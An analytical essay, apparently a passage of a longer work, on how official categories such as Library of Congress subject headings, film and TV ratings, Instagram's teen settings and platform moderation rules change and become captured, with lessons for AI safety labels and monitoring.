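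The students wanted "Undocumented immigrants", and the library refused because the term was not synonymous with "Illegal aliens". The library reconsidered after the American Library Association backed the students' proposal in January 2016. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Library of Congress Will Ditch Subject Heading “Illegal Aliens”*, it still objected that many of the people concerned have documents of some kind and that the law seldom uses the students' phrase. The first objection was reasonable, since someone who has overstayed a visa may have a passport, an expired visa and a driving licence.

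The library nevertheless decided on 22 March 2016 to drop the old heading. In its announcement, *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"* (2016, kept by the Antiracism Digital Library), it explained that people often misunderstood "aliens" and that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative. Two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", which cataloguers could use together, would replace it.

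Republicans in Congress objected, and one introduced a bill called the Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act. The House Appropriations Committee, which helps set the library's budget, told the library in a report on a spending bill to keep headings that matched the terms in federal immigration law, as C&amp;RL News' *Washington Hotline* reported. The American Library Association replied that the library had followed a rigorous and transparent process.

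Besides their power over the library's budget, the lawmakers had an argument for keeping the old term. The library's guidance allows cataloguers to consult statutes when they name a legal topic, and American immigration law uses "alien" throughout. But readers didn't need the old term to stay official in order to find material, because a cross-reference would have sent anyone who typed "illegal aliens" to the new headings. Both sides seem to have cared at least as much about which phrase the government's library endorsed as about whether readers could find what they were looking for.

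The American Library Association later complained that the library had shared no information about the heading since May 2016. In May 2017 Congress directed the library to publish its process for changing headings and to allow input from stakeholders, "including those in the congressional community". Bailund and colleagues trace the manual's instruction on neutral terminology to this directive.

On 12 November 2021 the library replaced the heading with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", rather than the pair it had announced in 2016. Some librarians objected that "illegal" remained. A critic quoted in infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive “Illegal Aliens” Subject Headings* (2021) thought the decision reflected a progressive wish to control language.

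The new headings also differ in scope from the old one. "Illegal aliens" referred to a group of people, while "Noncitizens" includes foreign students and permanent residents, and "Illegal immigration" refers to an activity. FDLP's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*, a notice for libraries that hold federal documents, gives the example of a report about deterring illegal employment that used to have a single heading for government policy on employing illegal aliens. The report now has one heading for policy on foreign workers and another for illegal immigration, so a reader who wants exactly the old subject has to combine them.

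### The Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario

The library can move much faster. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and to change Denali's name back to Mount McKinley. On 18 February the library announced 45 revisions to its headings and set the same day as the deadline for comments. The new names took effect in mid-March.

Changing one name can affect catalogue headings on many subjects. The Library of Congress (2025) list includes headings for coral reefs, dolphins and Second World War campaigns. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster gained the cross-reference "Gulf of America Oil Spill, 2010", although nobody called the gulf that at the time.

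The library said that it defers to the US Board on Geographic Names, which sets place names for federal use. In the blog post *Library of Congress*, the cataloguer Violet Fox (2026) acknowledges that this was its normal practice but objects to the speed of the changes and the loss of the usual comment period. The library's manual also tells cataloguers to consult other authorities, and the list departs from the board's choices elsewhere, for example by using "Great Britain". In a letter reprinted by Stephen's Lighthouse, a committee of the American Library Association argued that the changes had no literary warrant, since the name "Gulf of America" was less than a month old.

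On 27 August 2026, Trump ordered agencies to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America". The Library of Congress (2026) dropped the comment period for its proposed changes, citing a 1947 law on standardising place names, and approved them on 11 September, eight days after scheduling them. Berman, aged 92, had written to the library pleading "DON'T DO IT". The library also drafted changes to its classification, in which the entry for the military campaigns of 1813 would refer to "Lake America".

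| Heading | Time from announcement to change | Time for comments |
|---|---|---|
| "Illegal aliens" | 5 years and 8 months | A public survey, opened in May 2016 |
| "Mexico, Gulf of" | About 4 weeks | Less than a day |
| "Ontario, Lake" | 8 days | None |

An ordinary proposal can take far longer than the place names did. The Library of Congress (2025) list for May of that year included a proposal to replace "African American History Month" with "Black History Month", but comments were not due until March 2026. Some of that delay came from the library's move to a new catalogue system. Even so, the contrast suggests that the library's slow procedure gives little protection against capture, because officials can suspend it when the pressure comes from high enough. Fox notes that outsiders don't know whether anyone instructed the library to make the 2025 changes or whether its leaders acted to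 avoid trouble.

Canada's national library rejected the new name. Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026) reprints the library's announcement of a separate Canadian heading with the old name, which other libraries can download. The Online Books Page, a catalogue of free books, also planned to keep "Lake Ontario". Its editor explains on Everybody's Libraries that software can now translate between local and central headings, so a library can reject a term without giving up shared records. Smaller libraries that import their records automatically may lack the staff or software to do this.

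Another dispute began in June. *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress* (Misorski, 2026) asked librarians to support a working group's letters, one of which was about further changes to the library's headings.

### The case for a slow, central list

A catalogue is most useful when a search that worked last year still works today. If every library chose its own terms and changed them whenever usage shifted, a reader would have to guess which word each library used in each decade. Changing terms slowly also gives people time to notice mistakes, such as a new heading that duplicates an old one.

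Changing a heading also takes staff time. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) reported that the library would have to revise about 6,900 records. At three minutes each, that would take one person 345 hours, or almost nine working weeks, and thousands of other libraries had copies of the records. Search and replace is enough when the new heading covers the same books, as with Lake Ontario. When one heading becomes two, somebody has to look at each record and decide which applies. In 2020 the library refused to change "Juvenile delinquents" to "Juvenile prisoners" because examining every record would have been practically impossible.

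That refusal is understandable, but if cost is reason enough to keep a heading, the terms libraries have used most will be the hardest to correct. AI may lower that cost. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that Library of Congress staff had converted all 20.3 million catalogue records into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, partly to build tools that suggest headings. Such tools could speed up relabelling, but one that relies on old records may keep suggesting the old terms.

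Hope Olson, a scholar of library classification, objected to the very idea of a universal list. A librarian who wants one term for everybody has to imagine a typical reader. In 1951 David Haykin, who ran subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, wrote that a heading should be the term "the reader" would look for. Critics replied that this reader was in practice white, Christian, male, heterosexual and Western. Olson argued that the headings therefore perpetuate the dominance of a "mainstream patriarchal, Euro-settler culture" while appearing universal.

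Olson's criticism fits Dewey's 290s and the missing "White criminals" very well. It helps less with choosing a heading, because any single term will suit some readers better than others. Cross-references reduce this problem by letting people search in their own words, but they can't remove it, because one term still has to be the official one. They also do nothing for a subject such as "White flight" that has no heading of its own.

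### What carries over to AI

AI developers could easily copy some of the library's habits. The library publishes its reasons for rejecting proposed terms, which developers do not do for their monitoring lists. When it changes a heading, it also keeps the old name and the month of the change in the heading's record. If a developer kept similar records for "deception" or "toxicity", anyone comparing two years of results could see whether the definition had changed.

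A small company that wants a safety filter will probably adopt somebody else's categories, for economic reasons similar to those of small libraries, and inherit any faults in them. Canada's response to "Lake America" suggests a compromise. A developer could keep the shared list, override particular entries and publish a table that translates between the shared terms and its own.

The wording of a label matters less in an AI system than in a library catalogue. Library readers type headings and see them on the screen, so an insulting term does harm by itself. A probe's label may be visible only to engineers. If a developer renamed an "illegal aliens" probe "noncitizens" but kept the same weights and threshold, the probe would flag the same texts. People who wanted to change what it flags would have to argue about the definition and the examples, which are harder to see than a catalogue heading.

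Mistakes in a catalogue and in a model also have different consequences. If a cataloguer files a guide to tenants' rights under the wrong heading, the text is unchanged, and a tenant may still find it by title, author or luck. Guide Labs demonstrated with Steerling-8B that a developer can suppress a concept inside a model. If that concept were tenancy law, a tenant might see only a fluent answer, with no sign that the law was missing.

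Monitoring is closer to cataloguing as long as the developer keeps the original text. An engineer who adds a new concept can search old logs for it, much as a cataloguer can give an old book a new heading. But if a flag triggers a refusal, the model never writes the answer, and nobody can later check whether it would have been harmless.

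## What film and broadcast ratings show about labels set by an industry

The film industry set up and pays for the board that rates American films. This makes film ratings a closer precedent for the lists that AI companies apply to their own products than Library of Congress subject headings, since the Library does not sell the books it catalogues. Ratings also have consequences that subject headings lack, since an R rating can keep a 15-year-old out of a cinema. And they are old enough for researchers to have measured how their meaning has changed.

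### From the Production Code to age ratings

Chicago created the first local film censorship board in 1907 and put its police department in charge. By 1926, more than 100 cities had set up their own boards, according to *G is for Golden* (2018), a history of the ratings by the MPAA, the trade association that runs them. The boards' objections varied widely. Pennsylvania's board objected to any reference to pregnancy, arguing that thousands of children in the audience believed in the stork. The studios had no constitutional defence because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were a business and not protected speech.

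Hollywood's studios decided to censor themselves to head off censorship by others. In 1922 the studio heads chose William Hays to lead a new trade association, which adopted the Production Code in 1930. From 1934 a film needed the association's certificate before release, or its maker risked a $25,000 fine. The Code banned "lustful" kissing, toilet jokes and, in an early version, interracial relationships. It also banned material that might offend other countries, and its chief enforcer, Joseph Breen, used that clause to stop several anti-Nazi films before the Second World War.

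The Code changed much more slowly than film audiences did. The association didn't lift the ban on interracial relationships until 1956. Three years later, *Some Like It Hot* broke several of the remaining rules and was one of the year's biggest hits. When Jack Valenti took over the association in 1966, its staff were arguing with the makers of *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* over the word "screw", and the two sides settled on "hump the hostess" instead.

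In November 1968 Valenti replaced the Code with four ratings: G for general audiences, M for mature, R for restricted and X for adults only. Theatre owners agreed to enforce them. Parents found M confusing, so the association changed it to GP in 1970 and to PG in 1972. The association had decided what a film could contain under the Code, but directors could now include anything, and the rating affected only who could see the film.

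### How the board rates a film

The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) is a division of the association, which shortened its name to the Motion Picture Association (MPA) in 2019. Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the MPA's chairman appoints the head of CARA's board with the agreement of the president of the theatre owners' trade group. Every member must be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry. An ordinary rater must have a child aged between 5 and 15 on joining, can serve for up to seven years, and must leave once all their children are 21. CARA keeps most raters' names secret so that filmmakers and campaigners can't lobby them. In 2018 the board consisted of five mothers and four fathers, and its head said she recruited at places such as parent-teacher meetings and hair salons.

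The raters watch the whole film, and each fills in a ballot before any discussion. They are supposed to estimate which rating most American parents would choose, regardless of their own views. They then discuss the film, agree on a rating and write a descriptor, a short phrase that explains it. Descriptors have no fixed vocabulary, and the one for *Twister* included "intense depiction of very bad weather". A descriptor covers only the content that earned the rating, so the one for a film rated R for "sexual content" may leave out PG-13-level violence.

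Some criteria are nearly mechanical. A film that uses a harsher sexual swear word once, as an expletive, gets at least a PG-13. A second use means an R, unless two thirds of the raters think most parents would accept a PG-13 in context. The criterion for violence leaves more to judgement, since a PG-13 film may contain violence but "generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent violence". A long, bloodless battle with robots or a short, mild but realistic fight could both be rated PG-13.

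A producer who dislikes a rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal. Companies outside the MPA can also release a film unrated. Appeals board members come mainly from studios and theatre chains, though some are independents or outsiders, and nobody with an interest in the film may take part. The board watches the film, then the producer and CARA each get 15 minutes to argue and 10 to reply. Overturning a rating takes two thirds of the votes in a secret ballot, and members may vote to overturn it only if they find it "clearly erroneous".

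Appeals can only make a rating less restrictive. Producers and distributors can appeal, but only for the next less restrictive rating. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film deserved an R can complain but can't appeal. By September 2018 the association had rated 29,791 films, of which 428 had gone to appeal and 165 had won, or about 39% of those appealed. Still, 165 films in 50 years are too few to shift a rating category far by themselves, and members hearing an appeal must disregard a comparison with an older film if parents' values may have changed since.

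### The case for an industry board

The board claims little authority of its own, because its job under the rules is to reflect "the current values of the majority of American parents". The association uses surveys to check that it succeeds. In a Nielsen survey of 1,559 parents in 2018, 84% agreed that the ratings were accurate. MPA's *91% of American Parents Find Film Ratings Help Make Better Movie Choices* (2023) reported the same figure for accuracy. These results are consistent with decades of earlier polling. However, the association paid for that polling and commissioned the 2018 survey, and its ratings division published the 2023 survey.

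It is harder to establish what most parents want from a particular rating. Nielsen also asked parents to rate 15 imaginary films from written descriptions. On average, they began to choose R at about three uses of the F-word, which is slightly more lenient than the board's usual limit. But 68% of parents in the same survey thought PG-13 films should not contain the word at all. Almost half said PG-13 films had too many graphic sex scenes, although according to the MPAA they never have any. Some may have meant that even one would be too many. The view of the "majority of American parents" therefore depends on the question they are asked, and someone at CARA has to decide which answer to use.

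The association's other main argument is that self-regulation keeps the state out. CARA (2010) describes a choice between returning to government censorship and finding a system that worked for everyone involved. Government control was a real threat, as Dallas kept its own film board until 1993, and some legislators wanted government-mandated ratings after the Columbine school shooting in 1999. Theatre owners responded by checking identification for R-rated films. A mistaken R loses a studio some ticket sales but doesn't keep the film off the screen altogether, as a government censor's mistake can.

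This is a good argument for a private board, but not for one run by the studios' own trade association. An independent charity could keep the state out too. The studios also have a large financial interest in getting milder ratings. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that PG-13 films earn 76% more than R-rated ones on average. A milder rating wouldn't necessarily raise a film's earnings by that much, since the most expensive films tend to be made for a wide audience anyway.

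Under the rules, MPA members take no part in rating individual films, but *The Ratings Game*, by Waguespack and Sorenson, found that films distributed by member companies received more lenient ratings than independent films with a similar level of content. So did films with better-connected producers and directors. The study measured content using Kids-in-Mind, a website for parents, according to Robert H. Smith School of Business (2010). Those scores can miss differences of tone or context that would matter to a rater, and experienced studios may know better than newcomers exactly what to cut.

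Even so, this is the best evidence of capture in the film system, and it doesn't depend on anyone having interfered with a rating. Sorenson suggested that raters might be star-struck or feel pressure to be generous to famous names. In the law review article *Not Yet Rated*, Piepenburg argues that the industry has too little incentive to regulate itself and that ratings should be based on social science data. Such data would help with rating violence, because researchers have studied its effects on children, but it can't determine how much swearing a parent ought to tolerate.

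### How X became NC-17, and why PG-13 exists

The association registered its other ratings as trademarks but not X, so a producer could put an X on a film without showing it to the board. At first, serious films had the rating, including *A Clockwork Orange* and *Midnight Cowboy*, which won the Academy Award for best picture with an X. Pornographers then began using it to advertise their films. By 1990 most people took an X to mean pornography, and the association replaced it with NC-17.

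Other people changed what the public understood by X, although the board had not changed its definition, and the board had no legal means of stopping them. The association has since registered all five of its current ratings, and its rules forbid producers from applying them to their own films. The association also explains in the rules that NC-17 does not mean "obscene" or "pornographic", presumably because it expected the public to associate the new label with some of X's reputation.

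Until 1984 the film rating system had nothing between PG and R. That year *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* was rated PG, and parents were angry to find that it showed a man's beating heart being torn from his chest. Its director, Steven Spielberg, raised the problem with Valenti, and within months the association added PG-13 to fill the gap.

That omission was fixed quickly, probably because a powerful director wanted the change and the new category suited the studios. Smoking took longer to address. In a study of films from 1992 to 2003, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health found that 79% included some depiction related to smoking, but the board had not cited it as a reason for any of their ratings. The board began to consider smoking in its ratings in 2007.

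### Has the meaning of PG-13 drifted?

Smoking was a side issue in Thompson and Yokota's study, which mainly tested for threshold drift, or "ratings creep". They compared the official ratings of 1,906 films with content scores from two independent guides, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!. As Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004) and the Harvard Crimson's report describe, the films in a given category had become stronger over the period:

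| Rating | Violence | Sexual content | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG | Increased | Increased | No increase reported |
| PG-13 | Increased | Increased | Increased |
| R | No increase reported | Increased | Increased |

In one comparison, *The Santa Clause* (1994), rated PG, had less violence and sex than its 2002 sequel, rated G. The method assumes that the two guides' standards stayed the same. If their reviewers grew stricter, later films would have scored higher for the same content.

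Valenti called the study "deeply flawed" and told Esensten, in an interview for *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, that it treated every decade as if society had stayed the same. Even if he was right, the content could still have changed. If the board's job is to follow parents' current values, PG-13 should change meaning when those values change. But parents' expectations of the rating may be years out of date. Thompson pointed out that anyone who judged PG-13 by the films of a decade earlier would find some surprises. The board could rate every film correctly by the standards of its year and still mislead people who compared one decade with another.

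A film critic disputed the trend in National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'*, which points out that *Adventures in Babysitting* got a PG-13 in 1987 despite two emphatic uses of the F-word, drug references and children in danger from mobsters. *Big* and *Sixteen Candles* used the word and were rated PG. A few examples can't overturn an average over 1,906 films, and these all predate the study. But they suggest that the board was sometimes more relaxed about swearing in the 1980s than later, so the limits have probably not moved steadily in one direction.

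Another study disagreed with Thompson and Yokota about sex. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Under MPAA's Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (2010) describes an analysis of half of the 30 top-grossing films from each year between 1950 and 2006 (about 855 films). PG-13 films from 2001 to 2006 were significantly more violent than R-rated films from 1977 to 1984. Sexual content in R-rated films had become more explicit, but the researchers found no sign that explicit sex had moved from R into PG-13. The two results may be compatible, because PG-13 films could gain innuendo, which would raise their scores in a parents' guide, without gaining explicit sex.

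The best-known study of the trend, *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013), extended the sample to 2012, for a total of 945 films. Trained coders, who did not know a film's rating or year, divided each film into five-minute segments and marked those with violence. For films since 1985, they then marked the segments in which a character shot a living target with a handheld gun, and found 783.

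R-rated films averaged 2.15 segments with gun violence per hour and showed no trend. G and PG films averaged 1.26, and their rate fell slightly. The rate in PG-13 films was zero in 1985 and 1986, rose to about the level of R-rated films by 2009 and exceeded it in 2012. A later Annenberg Public Policy Center analysis found that the rise continued through 2015.

This is strong evidence that popular PG-13 films came to contain many more shootings. The comparison with R-rated films in any one year is weaker, because the sample from 1985 to 2012 had 166 PG-13 films and 119 R-rated ones. That is about six and four a year, so one action film could change an annual average a lot.

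It is also unclear whether the board broke its own rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) says that a PG-13 film is by definition supposed to have less violence than an R-rated one. But the coders counted energy-beam weapons as guns and didn't grade shootings by how graphic they were. A space adventure with 30 bloodless shootings would have a higher count than a crime drama with one horrifying murder. The PG-13 criterion allows plenty of unrealistic violence, so the board could have applied it faithfully to both films.

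In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find* (2013), an MPAA spokeswoman repeated that the ratings reflect parents' standards. The association's 2018 survey is consistent with that. It found that 79% of parents were very or extremely concerned about graphic sex scenes and 60% about graphic violence, which would explain why the limit on violence moved further. The figures would also fit a less flattering explanation, that studios pushed the limit where they expected the least resistance.

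### Television: networks that label their own programmes

The film board can watch everything it rates, but Valenti thought it "logistically impossible" for one body to rate all of American television. He told Esensten that the association would rate about 600 films that year, or 1,200 hours, while American television produced about 2,200 hours a day.

In 1996, Congress required manufacturers to put a V-chip in new television sets with screens of 13 inches or more. The chip reads a rating sent with each programme and blocks anything above the level a parent has chosen. The chip needs ratings to work, so the television industry introduced its own system in 1997. Networks generally rate their own programmes. A rating combines an age category, such as TV-PG or TV-14, with letters for content, including V for violence and S for sex.

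Dale Kunkel and colleagues examined the system soon after it began and found that 79% of programmes with violence did not have the V. Some of those omissions were legitimate, because the letter is meant for violence of at least moderate intensity, and a programme with one mild scuffle does not need it. But a parent who set the chip to block V would probably have expected it to stop far more than a fifth of violent programmes.

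Even a chip that worked perfectly would have let through most of the violent programmes in that study. A network that adds a V may lose viewers whose sets block the programme and advertisers who want to avoid violent shows. Leaving the V off has no downside for the network unless somebody complains, and complaints go to a monitoring board that the industry runs.

Congress later asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, to review the accuracy of the ratings and the work of the monitoring board. The commission's staff reported in May 2019 that the board was not accessible or transparent enough. They suggested public meetings, regular reports on complaints and spot checks of ratings. Spot checks would be particularly useful because only someone who has already watched a programme can complain about its rating.

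### Instagram's "PG-13" accounts

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram's Teen Accounts would be "guided by" the PG-13 rating. Instagram automatically places users under 18 in these accounts, and they need a parent's permission to leave the new default setting. TechRepublic's *Instagram Adds PG-13 Filters to Boost Teen Safety* quotes Meta as saying it wanted to align its policies with "an independent standard that parents are familiar with". Among other changes, Meta said it would hide or stop recommending posts with strong language, risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia, and block teenagers from seeing search results for terms such as "alcohol" and "gore".

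The description also covered AI. Van Soest (2025) reported at the time that PG-13 ratings would guide teenagers' AI experiences by default. The current version of Meta's announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), says that AIs should not give responses that would feel out of place in a film rated for ages 13 and over. It doesn't mention Meta's AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities), but "AI experiences" is broad enough to include them. Fortune (2025) reported that three days after the first announcement, Meta described separate controls that would let parents block particular characters or turn off chats with all of them.

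The MPA said that Meta had not contacted it beforehand. On 28 October its lawyer sent Meta a letter demanding that the company "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the film ratings. The letter called Meta's claims "false and highly misleading" (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). The MPA argued that parents rate films after watching them in full, whereas Meta seemed to rely heavily on AI and other automated tools. Meta replied that it had never meant to suggest a partnership and only wanted to help parents understand what their children would see.

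The film and Instagram procedures do have little in common:

| | A PG-13 film | Instagram's 13+ setting |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | One finished film, seen whole | Posts, accounts, search terms and AI replies |
| Who judges it | A small board of parents | Meta's systems, under guidelines that Meta refined with parents' feedback |
| Public explanation | A descriptor for each film | General policies |
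| Who can ask for a change | The producer, for a milder rating | Parents in a trial, who can ask Meta to hide a post |

The difference matters because the PG-13 criteria were written for whole films. Suppose a teenager watches 240 half-minute videos in two hours, each with one F-word. Every video could meet the PG-13 limit on swearing, but a two-hour film with 240 uses of the word would get an R. Meta avoids this problem by hiding posts with strong language, which is a stricter rule on swearing than the board's.

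The PG-13 label fits a chatbot even less well, because a conversation has no finished version for a board to watch and each teenager will have a different one. Testers could check a sample of replies against a written rule, but many of the board's judgements depend on context and on the work as a whole. The same reply about drugs might be fine as an answer to a homework question but alarming as the fiftieth message in a conversation with a lonely 14-year-old.

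Meta had its own procedure and consulted far more parents than the film board has members. It says it invited thousands of parents to judge real Instagram posts and collected more than three million ratings. Of the posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, fewer than 2% were considered inappropriate by most of the parents it asked in the United States and Britain. That is encouraging, although a post that 45% of parents objected to would not count towards the 2%. The announcement gives no similar figure for AI replies. Meta could have described this work under its own name, but by using "PG-13" it drew on the trust that other people had built in film ratings over nearly 60 years.

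In December Meta added a disclaimer and changed its wording to "inspired by" film ratings for ages 13 and over. Meta and the MPA announced a settlement on 31 March 2026, effective 15 April. According to MPA (2026), Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13. It also agreed to state that the MPA had not worked on the settings, does not endorse them and does not rate content on Instagram. The longer version of the disclaimer adds that a moderation system is not the same as a film ratings board, but it doesn't mention AI chats.

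The settlement changed how Meta describes the filter, but Meta said explicitly that its policies were staying the same. A parent who had relied on the comparison now has a more accurate description of the setting, while the teenager's feed and chatbot work as they did before.

The MPA could force even this much only because it owns the trademark. It had no trademark on the X rating when pornographers adopted it. Nobody owns most of the terms that AI developers borrow, so if a company says its filter detects "delusional" messages, no association of psychiatrists can use trademark law to stop it.

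Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) announced the setting's extension to more countries in April. It no longer uses "PG-13" but calls the setting Instagram's "13+ content rating", which a parent could easily take to mean that somebody had rated the content.

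## What content moderation shows about categories applied at scale

The film board rates a few hundred films a year and watches each one to the end, while social media companies and online shops sort posts, adverts and accounts by the billion. In September 2026 the European Commission's public database listed about 3.8 billion moderation decisions from the previous 180 days, or roughly 245 a second. Nobody could work at that speed without fixed categories, and AI developers who screen prompts and replies face much the same problem. Years of leaked rules, public policies and outside tests show how such categories work in practice.

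### From a policy to a decision

In 2008 Facebook's rulebook was a single page of things to remove, such as nudity and pictures of Hitler. It ended with an instruction to remove anything else that made the reviewer uncomfortable (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017, *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, ProPublica). Dave Willner, who reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, found this too loose. By the time he left in 2013, he had overseen the writing of a 15,000-word replacement.

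The team started from John Stuart Mill's principle that only preventing harm to others justifies restricting what people do. At first they applied it to physical harm and banned credible threats. They later decided this was too narrow and added other harms. Staff turned the principle into categories with definitions and exceptions, then into training slides with test questions. Reviewers had seconds to apply the categories to each post, and the company audited every reviewer's work weekly.

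Software now does much of the sorting. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) quotes Facebook's explanation that its AI typically removes or demotes a post when it is "confident enough" of a violation. Someone at the company therefore has to set a threshold, as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini probes. The AI also chooses posts for human review based on their severity, how widely they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Companies commonly train these classifiers on reviewers' past decisions, so a fault in the reviewers' instructions can carry over into the software.

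### "White men" and "black children"

According to a quiz question on one of the leaked training slides, Facebook protected white men from hate speech but not female drivers or black children.

Facebook removed slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack when they targeted people by a protected trait. The protected traits were race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. If a description combined several traits, every one of them had to be on the list:

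covered = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is 1 if the trait is on the list and 0 if it is not.

| Group | First trait | Second trait | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race: 1 | Sex: 1 | Yes |
| Black children | Race: 1 | Age: 0 | No |
| Female drivers | Sex: 1 | Driving: 0 | No |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion: 1 | Being radicalised: 0 | No |

Under this formula, adding a word to the description of a protected group could remove the group's protection but never strengthen it. In 2017 the US congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of all "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook's reviewers left the post up. They removed a post in which Didi Delgado, a Black Lives Matter activist, called all white people racist, and the company disabled her account for a week.

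ProPublica's source said that Facebook left out subgroups because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and its default was to allow speech. If Facebook had instead protected every group with at least one trait on the list, "Catholic bishops" would have been a protected group, and an angry post about bishops who covered up child abuse might have counted as hate speech. Still, nobody trying to protect vulnerable people would choose to leave out black children. Facebook's trainers had evidently noticed that the rule did this, because they included the example in a quiz.

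The law professor Danielle Citron objected that Facebook's rules would "protect the people who least need it". The rules treated attacks on every race and sex as equivalent, regardless of how much harm an attack was likely to do. The exceptions also came to draw very fine distinctions. After large numbers of Syrians arrived in Europe, Facebook gave migrants partial protection, which allowed users to call them "filthy" but not "filth".

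Facebook later added age to its list of protected characteristics, so black children became a protected group. By 2020 it had also begun protecting subgroups by default, and its public standards covered every subset of a protected group except those described as having committed violent crimes or sexual offences. The Washington Post reported that year that Facebook had also changed its detection software to give lower priority to contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans. The written policy still covered those groups, so someone who read only the policy would not have known that enforcement had changed.

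### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compares the old and new versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Meta renamed the "hate speech" section "hateful conduct" and deleted a statement that such speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion". It also deleted every mention of offline violence that might result.

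Meta also now lets users allege that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, so Fortune (2025) concluded that users may call gay people mentally ill. The policy otherwise prohibits allegations of mental illness based on a protected trait, so this exception gives some groups less protection than others. Meta also now allows arguments for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender. CNN (2025) reported that Meta had dropped a ban on denying that a protected group exists.

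Meta justified this by saying that these subjects are part of political and religious debate. That is a good reason to allow an argument about whether women should serve in combat, which legislators discuss openly, but a weaker reason to allow someone to call a gay stranger mentally ill, which is more often an insult than a contribution to debate.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the recent elections as a reason for the changes. Donald Trump, then president-elect, said they were "probably" a response to his own threats against Zuckerberg. This fits the pattern of capture, but outsiders can't rule out that Zuckerberg changed his mind or wanted to please users who disliked the old rules.

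The Library of Congress published its proposed headings for the Gulf of Mexico but allowed less than a day for comments. Meta put its new definitions into effect without first publishing a draft. The digital rights group EFF later said it had been wrong to respond to Meta's announcement video before any of the changes appeared in the written policies.

The new vocabulary also affects Meta's reports to regulators. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* describes how Meta moved hate speech into broader categories in its European risk reports, while Google replaced some established terms with less charged ones. If Meta's count of hateful posts then falls, readers will have to work out whether the drop reflects fewer hateful posts or a change in how Meta counts them.

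### One company's definition of "toxicity"

A category can also spread beyond the company that defined it. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective, a free service that scores comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 1. It grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate readers' comments. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to test their models' output and remove harmful training data.

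Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive others out of the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition requires both conditions, but the instructions for labelling the training data let people mark a comment as toxic if it met either one. Suppose that 20 comments in 100 are rude, ten are likely to drive people away, and five of those ten are also rude. The definition would cover five comments, and the instructions would cover 25.

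The link between toxic posts and people leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. The same post can repel one reader and draw another into an argument, but Perspective scored text without information about who wrote it or who would read it.

Users could easily misread the score too. Jigsaw normalised it on data in which half the comments were toxic. If 0.9 means a 90% chance in such data, the odds are 9 to 1. In a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same comment are

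9 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16%. A moderator who deleted everything above 0.9, thinking that nine in ten such comments were toxic, could delete a lot of harmless ones.

### The dialect audits and what Jigsaw changed

In a 2019 study of racial bias in hate speech detection, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although "his ass" can simply mean "him" in African American English. To see how common such errors were beyond a few chosen phrases, the team also trained its own classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. These classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on all five datasets they tested.

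The larger tests show that the problem was widespread in the field, but they don't measure how large it was in Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and concluded that it also flagged African American English disproportionately. Outsiders could not trace the cause, because Jigsaw had not documented who the labellers were or how they worked.

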